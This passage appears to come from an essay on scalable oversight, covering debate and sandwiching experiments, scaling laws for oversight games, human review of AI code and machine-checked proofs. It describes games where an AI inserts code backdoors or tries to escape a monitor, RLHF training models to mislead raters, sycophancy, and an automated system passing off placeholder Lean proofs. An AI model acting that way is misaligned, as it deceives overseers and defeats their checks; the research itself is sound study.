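To use the threshold rule well, the grid operator needs to know how often false claims would sound convincing. Researchers have begun to measure this by having people or weaker AI models judge the answers of stronger systems.

### How the experiments work

In the usual design, the experimenters know the correct answers and the judge doesn't. An AI system helps the judge, for example by debating a copy of itself or finding sources, and the experimenters count how often the judge picks the correct answer. To ensure that the judge knows less than the AI system, they may withhold from the judge a text that the system can read, choose subjects that few people know, or use a weaker AI model as the judge. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra named this design "sandwiching", because the AI system's ability falls between the judge's and the experts'.

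Sandwiching can't directly test claims that are beyond all human knowledge, because nobody could check the judges' answers. Suppose a forecast of a grid collapse rested on physics that no engineer had worked out. Researchers could wait to see whether the grid failed, but a forecast can come true even if the reasons for it were wrong. For such claims, researchers have to extrapolate from experiments with a smaller gap between judge and system, where an expert still knows the answer.

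The results also depend on what debate is compared with. Most studies compare it with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. The experimenters usually assign that answer at random, so the adviser is right only half the time, no better than guessing. A real adviser would normally do better. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, therefore recommend the harder test of whether the judge does better than someone who accepts the system's own answer.

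Early results were mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* notes that debate beat consultancy in 2023 when the debaters could read a text and the judge couldn't. A 2024 study found that when the debaters had no such advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

### How success changes as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as an overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer (the "Guard") and a system trying to defeat oversight ("Houdini").

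- **Mafia:** Five villagers try to work out, by discussion and voting, which player is secretly eliminating them.
- **Debate:** Two debaters argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge who can't see the source text picks one.
- **Backdoor Code:** Houdini alters a program so that it passes its usual tests but gives a wrong result for one secret input, and the Guard inspects the code.
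- **Wargames:** A fictional company's AI system tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates and decides who won.

Engels and colleagues rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard's expected chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

With equal ratings, the Guard has a 50% chance of winning. If Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard's chance falls to 1 in 11, or about 9%.

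Each model also has a rating for general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. A gap of 400 points means that users would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The same gap can produce quite different odds in an oversight game, because general ability helps more in some roles than in others. Engels and colleagues assume that skill in a role stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and then levels off.

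In Debate and Wargames, stronger models made better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Mafia, stronger models played both roles better, but improved faster as villagers. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped attackers more than it helped inspectors. Stronger attackers more often produced a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker attackers.

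The success rates that Engels and colleagues report for a gap of 400 are estimates for "nested" oversight, not measured win rates. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, until the chain reaches the target. Every step must succeed. If skill in both roles rises one point for each point of general ability, a chain of $n$ equal steps succeeds with probability

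$$p(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(\Delta_d - \Delta_g + \Delta_g/n)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

Here $\Delta_g$ is the target's lead over the first overseer in general ability, and $\Delta_d$ is the target's rating as Houdini minus the first overseer's rating as Guard. With $\Delta_g = 500$ and $\Delta_d = 300$, a single direct check succeeds 15% of the time, two steps 18% and three steps 16%. Each extra step makes the individual checks easier but adds another chance to fail.

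For the four games, Engels and colleagues used the slopes they had measured and the best number of steps.

| Game | Role that gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate's estimated success rate is only 1.7 percentage points better than guessing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites it as the most successful of the four games, and it seems far ahead, but a judge who flips a coin wins half of all debates, while a Guard playing at random almost never wins the other games.

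The estimates for a 400-point gap are also extrapolations, since the weakest and strongest models in the study were 274 points apart in general ability. They assume that the fitted lines continue beyond that range. At larger gaps, the estimated success rates mostly fall further, and Debate's levels off near 50%.

That decline suggests that oversight will get harder as systems improve, even with a chain of AI helpers. No person played any of the games, so the results don't provide a failure rate for human overseers. Nobody knows what rating a grid engineer with a simulator and a telephone would get. Recchia and colleagues also doubt the encouraging slope in Debate, because the questions stayed equally hard throughout and the better judges may simply have known more of the answers.

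### People judging debates

Two recent studies tested debate with human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether factual claims about the disease were true, such as one about how well homemade masks work. In some sessions, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In others, one copy argued for a randomly assigned answer. The judges could ask questions, and a session took about eleven minutes.

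Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 sessions, while accuracy with the single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate had the largest advantage among judges with mainstream views, whose final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with the adviser. Among sceptical judges, the difference was under five points and could have been due to chance.

When a judge started with the correct answer and a single adviser argued against it, the judge kept that answer only 49% of the time. When the adviser correctly argued against a judge's wrong answer, 75% of judges changed their minds.

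*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, describes a larger set of experiments with 507 people. The questions covered ten subjects in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each judge read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns each. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, while in the groups with a single adviser it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

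The improvement is smaller than it looks. The experimenters had chosen judges so that about half began with a false belief about the subject, and the debate group started below 50%. Guessing alone would have raised its accuracy to about 50%. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. If the group was that size, its final score isn't reliably better than guessing.

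Combining several judges' answers seemed to help more. When the researchers counted votes from small groups, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. It stayed at about 62% when the judges discussed their answers with each other. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges, but only about a quarter of judgments were made with that much confidence. A grid company with enough operators on duty could ask two or three of them for separate answers and how confident they are.

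Debate didn't consistently help AI judges. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Rahman and colleagues had earlier reported a more encouraging result, in which models role-playing as particular people reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, better than the human judges. Because AI judges are much faster than people, it matters a great deal which result holds for future systems.

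### People checking an AI system's answers

In practice, a person often sees a system's answer before trying to check it. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation with 192 people, who each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The participants could question GPT-3.5, and the researchers told them it was usually right. When asked directly, the model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

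Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answers. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, and this made no clear difference overall, but they did better than the other half on questions the model got wrong, which is where oversight is most useful.

The researchers also looked at 72 conversations in which a participant reached the correct answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant had drawn out a contradiction, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions probably won't work against a system that makes consistent mistakes or is good at deceiving people.

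Their second study gave people more time and better tools. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer, then spent about twenty minutes researching it online. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. Those with suggestions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without and 75% for GPT-4 itself. Ten people who did the research without AI help also averaged 73%.

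The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including in a group that could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A person who finds that one detail of an answer is true may trust the rest too much.

These results contradict a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people who talked to the model for longer were right less often. They suspect that participants did well partly by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy becomes less useful as models learn what people know.

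### Showing evidence instead of verdicts

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that help from an AI fact-checker worked better, at least for a while. They asked people to check individual sentences written by the company's Gemini models. The fact-checker searched the web, chose quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. On 1,918 sentences, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for a person working alone.

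The fact-checker also reported its confidence, and it was much less accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the fact-checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then showed separate groups different parts of the fact-checker's output for the difficult sentences. Only the search results and quotations, shown without the reasoning or verdict, clearly helped. People who saw them were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people without help. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were right 79% of the time, compared with 71% without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64% and 62%.

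Adding the reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the fact-checker was right but less accurate when it was wrong, so overall accuracy didn't improve. A short debate with one case for each verdict prevented the drop when the fact-checker was wrong, but it didn't improve overall accuracy either. Using quotations for the difficult sentences, and again taking the majority verdict of several people, raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%.

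In a later round, people from the same pool had become better at the task and were right 82.7% of the time without help across the full set. The quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and seeing the full output with its verdict and confidence lowered it. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers need to keep adapting the help as people's skills change.

American courts review millions of default judgments a year, in which a defendant hasn't responded to a lawsuit. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that compares each case with a fixed list of legal requirements and cites the documents behind its recommendations. It reduced errors by up to 62% and review time by up to 34%, with the largest gains on requirements that involved searching through many documents. This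 assistant showed its recommendations, unlike Jain and colleagues' most useful version. This may have worked because the requirements were known in advance and a reviewer could check each one against a cited document.

A grid system could similarly show the operator the three or four meter readings that matter, next to limits that engineers had agreed on beforehand, instead of a long case for cutting off the district. This wouldn't help much with a new kind of collapse, because the engineers wouldn't have known which readings to list.

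### Training on approval

AI companies train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If people sometimes give high ratings to convincing mistakes, this training could make the model's mistakes more convincing.

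Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. They approved more of the work after the models were trained, though it was hardly more accurate. In one of the story experiments, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

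A later review casts serious doubt on these numbers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The second model, which predicted the ratings, wasn't given the stories. Training therefore had no good way to reward correct answers and could reward only arguments that sounded right.

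Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments with a newer model and gave both models the full text. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was learning to mislead. When they cut the stories short again, the model learned little, but the original effect didn't return, so it is unclear exactly what caused it. They found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't retrain the programming model or rerun the tests with people.

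Chandna and colleagues still accept the general worry. They say that training on user feedback has already given models in real products an incentive to mislead people. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how a related problem can arise. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the model that predicts their ratings learns to score agreement highly. Further training then makes the AI system more likely to agree with users, even when they are wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily.

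The repaired experiment suggests that before training a grid system on people's approval, engineers should make sure it has the information it needs to be right. It also suggests taking the ratings from later audits rather than from the operator's four-minute verdicts.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The largest experiments on persuasive AI studied political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds about one of 707 issues. The researchers measured how far people's agreement with a statement moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. They also assessed the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

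Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27% more so. Making a model larger had less effect. Ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, and tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction just to be persuasive. When told to provide facts and evidence, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. In a conversation of average length, about nine minutes, a person would encounter a new claim roughly every twenty seconds. Few people could check claims that quickly, which may partly explain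 why a long list of them is persuasive.

Political opinions often have no correct answer, so the study doesn't measure how often people end up believing something false. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. In its experiments, a model argued either for or against a conspiracy theory. Instructing the model to be accurate in one experiment reduced its ability to increase belief in the conspiracies by about two-thirds, while its arguments against them worked as well as before.

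The model that argued for conspiracies still increased belief by 4.6 points. It did so partly by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context, much like the misleading debater in Holland and colleagues' bridge example.

### Deadlines and lost skills

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when contrary evidence is available. Recchia and colleagues cite a review in which Lyell and Coiera found that the bias gets worse when people have more to think about. Mitchell and colleagues add that people agree with a system more often if they see its decision before forming their own. Jain and colleagues cite experiments in which asking people to decide first reduced the problem. Deciding first would use some of the grid operator's four minutes, but reading the frequency meter before opening the system's request might take only a few seconds.

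There is little direct evidence about deadlines. Wen and colleagues gave everyone the same time for a given task, so their results can't separate the effect of the time limit from that of the task. Participants spent about seven minutes per question in Recchia and colleagues' first study and about twenty minutes on research in the second, yet final accuracy was similar, at 71% and roughly 74%. This comparison is also confounded, because the two studies used different people, questions and models, but it suggests that extra time may not help much when people lack the background to use it. In the second study, a later group could take longer than twenty minutes, but few chose to.

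A better test would be a drill in which operators were randomly assigned four minutes, forty minutes or four hours to judge a mix of sound and unsound requests. Researchers would have to count the sound requests operators rejected as well as the unsound ones they accepted, because otherwise an operator who rejected everything could look like an expert.

Relying on AI may also leave people less able to check it, as Shen and Tamkin found with developers learning a new programming library. Mitchell and colleagues warn that experienced people's skills can also fade as a system takes over their work. The fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study improved with practice, but they did the checking themselves. Grid operators could get comparable practice from regular drills without the system, though neither study tested whether drills would preserve their skills.

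### Where the results agree and clash

Across the studies, people often followed a single adviser when it was wrong. The results for debate differ, partly because the studies compared it with advisers of different reliability. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges with a single adviser gave the correct answer in 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If those rates had held for a more reliable adviser, judges would have been more accurate with it than with debate as long as it was right more than about 70% of the time. The models in Recchia and colleagues' studies were right 75% of the time, which helps explain why simply accepting their answers was hard to beat.

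However, average accuracy is a poor measure of oversight. Someone who always accepts the system's answer scores 75% if the system is right 75% of the time, but never catches a mistake. The table therefore treats right and wrong claims separately, and applies figures from these experiments to a warning that starts with a 10% chance of being right. For debate, it assumes that judges recognise true and false claims equally well.

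| What people saw | Accept if right | Accept if wrong | Probability if they accept | Probability if they reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single adviser (Rahman and colleagues) | 84% | 63% | 13% | 4.6% |
| A debate (Rahman and colleagues) | 70% | 30% | 21% | 4.5% |
| Quotations without a verdict (Jain and colleagues) | 79% | 36% | 20% | 3.5% |

These figures are rough, and they include what people already knew or could find out for themselves. All three kinds of help would be just enough to let the person's judgment decide whether to cut off the district, where the threshold is 5%. But even a debate that convinced the operator would leave the probability far below the 91% threshold for the transformers.

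The grid operator might well do worse than this. Participants in Jain and colleagues' study took about four minutes per item, which is all the time the operator has, and they were checking only one sentence.

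## What people check in practice in software and mathematics

People in an experiment know they are being scored. Records of ordinary work show how much people check when nobody knows the answer in advance and other tasks are waiting. In software, reviewers now comment on a much smaller share of the code they approve than they did in early 2024. In mathematics, people have accepted, with good reason, proofs that nobody has read in full.

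### Reviewing code

In many software projects, a programmer submits each change as a "pull request". A colleague reads it, comments on particular lines and approves it before it becomes part of the program. The comments stay on record, and Bodkin and colleagues counted them for 224 organisations that develop AI software in public on GitHub, a website for sharing code. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026.

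They detected AI use from traces that coding tools leave behind, such as a note in the change that names the tool, an account that belongs to an agent, or a standard prefix in the branch name. They found no traces in early 2024, but 3% of pull requests had them at the end of 2025 and about 17% did by the second quarter of 2026.

The true share is higher, because some tools leave no trace by default and some projects merge changes in a way that erases the evidence. Regular contributors with no detected AI use submitted 2.3 times as much code in spring 2026 as in early 2024, which would be surprising if none of them were using AI. False alarms affect the share less. Bodkin and colleagues could confirm AI use in just 42% of a sample of changes flagged only by the prefix "claude/", but leaving out the doubtful cases lowers the overall share by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

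They counted a change as reviewed if at least one person other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

| Who submitted the change | Reviewed, March 2024 | Reviewed, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contributor, no AI detected | 78% | 79% |
| Ordinary contributor, AI detected | no cases | 72% |
| High-volume account | 48% | 24% |

So people still review most changes from ordinary contributors. The gap between the first two rows disappears if projects are weighted by their number of contributors instead of their number of merged changes. The 42 high-volume accounts each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, and their share of all merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. Part of the fall in their review rate comes from a change in which projects were active. Bodkin and colleagues selected these accounts by volume alone, so some may not use AI.

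The rate of comments fell much more clearly. In early 2024, reviewers left about one comment for every 250 lines changed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of that level for changes with detected AI use, or about one comment every 700 lines, and to 46% for other changes, or about one every 550. These figures include only changes that a person reviewed, so they leave out the growing number that nobody looked at.

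Reviewers may be commenting less often because they have more code to review, rather than because they are making less effort. The median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code in spring 2026 as in early 2024. If reviewers comment 46% as often on 2.8 times as many lines, they write about 1.3 times as many comments as before. This is only a rough check because the two figures describe different groups, but it suggests that reviewers are doing at least as much work as before and spreading it over far more code. More reviewers would help with the added volume.

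### Why comments are a poor measure of understanding

Comment counts are useful but imperfect evidence of how well a change was reviewed. Bodkin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which participation in reviews predicted how many defects turned up after release, and in which reviewers named understanding the change as their main difficulty. But a reviewer can read five hundred lines closely, find nothing wrong and leave no comments, or leave ten comments about variable names and miss that the design is unsound.

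The way the researchers counted may also exaggerate the fall. They included automatically generated files, so a change with ten important lines and a thousand routine ones has a low comment rate even if the reviewer studied the ten. They left out general remarks in review summaries and could not count conversations held elsewhere. Automated reviewers may also have taken over some of the minor comments that people used to make.

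A healthy count can be just as misleading. In a hypothetical example from Bodkin and colleagues, a team builds a tool that runs experiments and promotes the best result for other teams to use. Coworkers have reviewed every change in the normal time, and all the automatic tests pass. When an auditor asks how the tool handles an experiment that stops early, the team's leader says the tool excludes it. In fact, the tool fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed experiments. An unfinished experiment could therefore come first, and nobody on the team knows whether that has happened.

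### What staff at AI companies say

The study covers public projects, but AI companies do most of their work in private. Bodkin and colleagues collected some statements from inside these companies. Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. One of its employees described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code. A colleague who posts as roon said staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of Astra, OpenAI's leading model, to read what the first one produced. According to roon, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

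In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, published a list of stages of AI adoption and put Anthropic at the third. At that stage, automatic reviews guard against mistakes and people step in only for exceptions. At the fourth, hundreds or thousands of agents work at once, and Claude starts most of them. By contrast, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that engineers approve Google's AI-written code, but people sometimes approve code without reading it.

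These remarks come from individuals, and Bodkin and colleagues chose them to support their case for testing whether staff understand their own work. AI companies also have a commercial reason to describe themselves as highly automated. Still, the remarks agree with Anthropic's figures. In August 2026 the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. That person could do all three by looking only at results, without understanding the code.

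### Approving what agents ask to do

Coding agents also ask permission while they work, for instance before they run a command or delete a file. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve one request after another to keep the agent going while they try to get their own work done. There are few published figures on how often users approve these requests. OpenAI and Anthropic do report how often people intervene in an agent's work, but a person may intervene because they read the code and found a mistake or because the program crashed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that there is also little data on how often errors introduced by AI get past human review.

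An approval rate alone would be weak evidence of how well a user checks an agent's requests. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 requests are harmful, and the user approves 980. The approval rate is 98% whether the user refused all 20 harmful requests or refused 20 harmless ones and approved every harmful one. To distinguish these cases, a company would need to run something like the drill for grid operators, inserting harmful requests where they could do no damage.

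### How supervising agents may erode skills

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people also become worse at supervising the more they use agents, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer".

When an agent takes over looking for evidence, weighing explanations and working out why something broke, its supervisor gets less practice at these tasks and gradually becomes slower to notice that a result looks wrong. Supervisors also lose track of where a task stands, because they are watching rather than taking part, and a reliable agent gives them little reason to pay attention. When the agent does fail, they have to take over with rusty skills and an incomplete understanding of the task. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this pattern in 1983 as an irony of automation, because operators become less prepared to step in as machines become more capable.

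Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts when supervising coding agents. They treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but they miss errors that the tests don't cover. People new to a task are worse off because they may never learn enough to supervise it. Uncritical feedback from any of these users could also worsen the known problems of training AI on human approval.

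The argument is plausible, but some steps have stronger evidence than others. Researchers have studied automation and attention for decades, but much of the evidence on AI agents is recent and consists of developers' own accounts. One frequently cited experiment found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that task is very different from supervising software. Shen and Tamkin's experiments on learning a programming library are more relevant, though they concern people acquiring a skill rather than losing one. A more direct test would give experienced reviewers programs with known bugs before and after a year of working with agents.

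Chan and colleagues think automation could also make supervision easier. Agents that take over routine coding leave people more time to review. Agents produce detailed logs, and companies can monitor agents continuously, which human employees wouldn't accept. Chan and colleagues compare this with programmers' move from assembly, the instructions that a processor carries out directly, to languages closer to mathematics or English. Most programmers today can't read the assembly behind their own programs, but they can build more complicated software that still does roughly what they intend.

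The comparison with compilers, the programs that translate programmers' code into assembly, is a good one, but the code a compiler translates has an exact meaning. Although compilers have occasional bugs, it is therefore clear what a correct translation would be. A request to an agent in ordinary English has no exact meaning, and two competent programmers could fulfil it with programs that behave differently. If people could state exactly what they wanted and use a reliable program to confirm that they had got it, as mathematicians often can, they would have much less need to read the code or proof itself.

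### How a small program checks a proof

A published proof leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The check has so many steps that people leave it to a computer. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking.

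A number $n$ is even if $n = k + k$ for some whole number $k$. A proof that 6 is even has to supply a number, 3, and a reason why 6 equals 3 + 3. The kernel checks that 3 is a whole number, works out the sum, compares it with 6, and checks that logic allows a "there is a $k$" claim to follow from an example. Later proofs can then use the result. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would consist of an enormous number of the same kinds of small steps.

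A proof assistant's kernel would accept a valid formal proof from a professor, an AI system or someone who guessed it, because the proof is a certificate that can be checked without knowing how it was found. The factors of 8,051 can be checked in the same way, by multiplying 83 by 97.

The checker itself could have a bug, and in 2026 Lean's developers reported one that affected its soundness, meaning its ability to reject false proofs. The usual defence is to run several checkers written by different people, because a false proof would then have to pass all of them. For the Riemann proof, Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, compiled all 175,187 files, ran each one through Lean's kernel, and used a second, independently written kernel to check the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the result depends. Neither kernel found an error.

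Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, so the same company's AI helped both to find the proof and to check it. The two might share a blind spot, which would be a serious weakness in code review, but it matters much less here because Rubinstein published his scripts and other people got the same result on their own machines. The Lean and Mathlib communities also ran their checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere. Formal proofs show that two of their checkers cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory.

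On 25 November, five days after the original release, Luke Sernau posted a much shorter version that he had produced with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic. It proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run. Reading it at five seconds a line would take under three working weeks, compared with about twelve working years for the original.

Someone who spent those three weeks reading might still not understand the proof, because five seconds is a short time to read a dense line of mathematics. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released only the Lean code because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres also reports that a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, which had not been machine-checked, appeared at about the same time. Within hours,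 readers using AI models had reported problems in it. A person could read Masullo's draft far more easily than the 17 million lines, but had much less reason to believe it.

### What people still have to check

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but people have to check that the statement means what they think it means. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. The Lean version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and the two sides are equal when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all zero. Yet it looks right, and Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement.

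That mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that made the theorem easier than intended would be worse, because the proof would pass every check and people would think they had a much stronger result than they did.

Reading the statement can itself take a lot of work. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case, because experts had already examined its formal version as part of Mathlib, Lean's main library. Xena contrasts this with a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. Somebody would have to check those definitions before a proof could establish much.

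The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra, shows both the benefits and the limits of machine checking. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof over several decades, and it fills thousands of journal pages. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues converted it into 43.1 million lines of Lean. While doing so, they found an issue in a published argument and had to use a different one. Reading the whole proof at five seconds a line would take about thirty working years. Its final statement depends on only about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, which would take one day to read at that speed but much longer to check properly. Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence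 that the definitions are right is that the proof works.

A formal proof can also be valid but prove something other than what the paper claims. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, with Lean code for about 290 of the results. For around 38 of those, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw a paper, some Lean code and the word "verified" could easily assume that the main theorem had been checked.

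### Two attempts at the unit-distance result

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured an upper limit. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with methods from a distant part of number theory. Nine mathematicians confirmed the argument by reading it and published a simpler account on the same day. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes two other teams' attempts to put the argument into Lean.

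The first team gave the job to an automated system. The proof needed advanced number theory that nobody had yet added to Lean's libraries, so the system filled the gap with placeholders that had the right form for Lean to accept but proved nothing. It was as if an engineer had defined a "safe load" as any number and then proved that the load on a line was safe.

The second team finished its version by assuming the two deepest results that the argument needed, so its theorem has the form "if these two results are true, Erdős's conjecture is false". This is respectable work, because mathematicians already accept both results and the team stated them openly. But it is weaker than a complete formal proof, and the standard check of listing every axiom a proof relies on would not show the difference. When Rubinstein used Lean to list the axioms behind the Riemann proof, he found only the three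 standard ones. Such a list includes any assumption added as an axiom, but not one stated after the "if" in a theorem. To find that, a person has to read the theorem and know enough of the subject to recognise what it assumes.

### Whether correctness is enough

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes trust in mathematics as moving from the referee, an expert who reads a paper before publication, to the Lean compiler. Many mathematicians think something important could be lost in this shift. In September 2026, Tao published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that he signed with 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they regard solving problems as a way to reach understanding, and they fear that AI companies are sacrificing understanding in pursuit of solutions.

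After someone solved a famous problem, other mathematicians used to spend years discussing the solution, simplifying it and connecting it with what they already knew, until an ordinary student could learn it from a textbook. Some of the ideas eventually became tools that everyone uses. The signatories base their case on this process, and say that ideas from AI won't become "fully alive" unless mathematicians are willing to do the same for them. They also worry about students, who develop their skills by working on problems that AI can now solve directly. If solutions arrive faster than people can absorb them, fewer people may develop the skills to understand them.

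Several essays on Tao's blog extend the argument. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people who lack understanding don't know what to ask, so they can't leave the understanding to someone else and just ask for the answers they need. Sahai (2026), in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, recalls fellow students who gave up on research because the best students grasped new ideas so much faster than they did, and expects that all mathematicians will soon know how those students felt.

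A theorem may be useful even if no one understands its proof. Hales values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in supporting science and civilisation. In 1976, Gary Miller published a method for testing whether a number is prime that is certain to work if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. Programmers can now treat that method as certain to work without reading the proof. But Campante (2026), in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, asks what use knowledge is if people can't understand it well enough to apply it.

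Both sides seem to be right about different cases. Miller's method shows that correctness can be enough when people settled long ago what they needed to know. Cohn's objection applies when they still have to work out what to ask, as they usually do in research. Park calls a proof "a product" and understanding "a capacity," and checking correctness takes more of that capacity than it appears to. The experts who vetted the formal version of the Riemann hypothesis, and who can spot an assumption hidden in a theorem, learned these skills in the kind of community that Tao and the other signatories want to protect.

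### Why urgent claims resemble software

Code review and machine-checked mathematics require people to judge different things. A code reviewer decides whether a change does what its users need, and usually nobody has written those needs down exactly. Tests help, but they cover only the situations someone thought to test. In machine-checked mathematics, people judge a statement and a few checking programs, however long the rest of the argument is.

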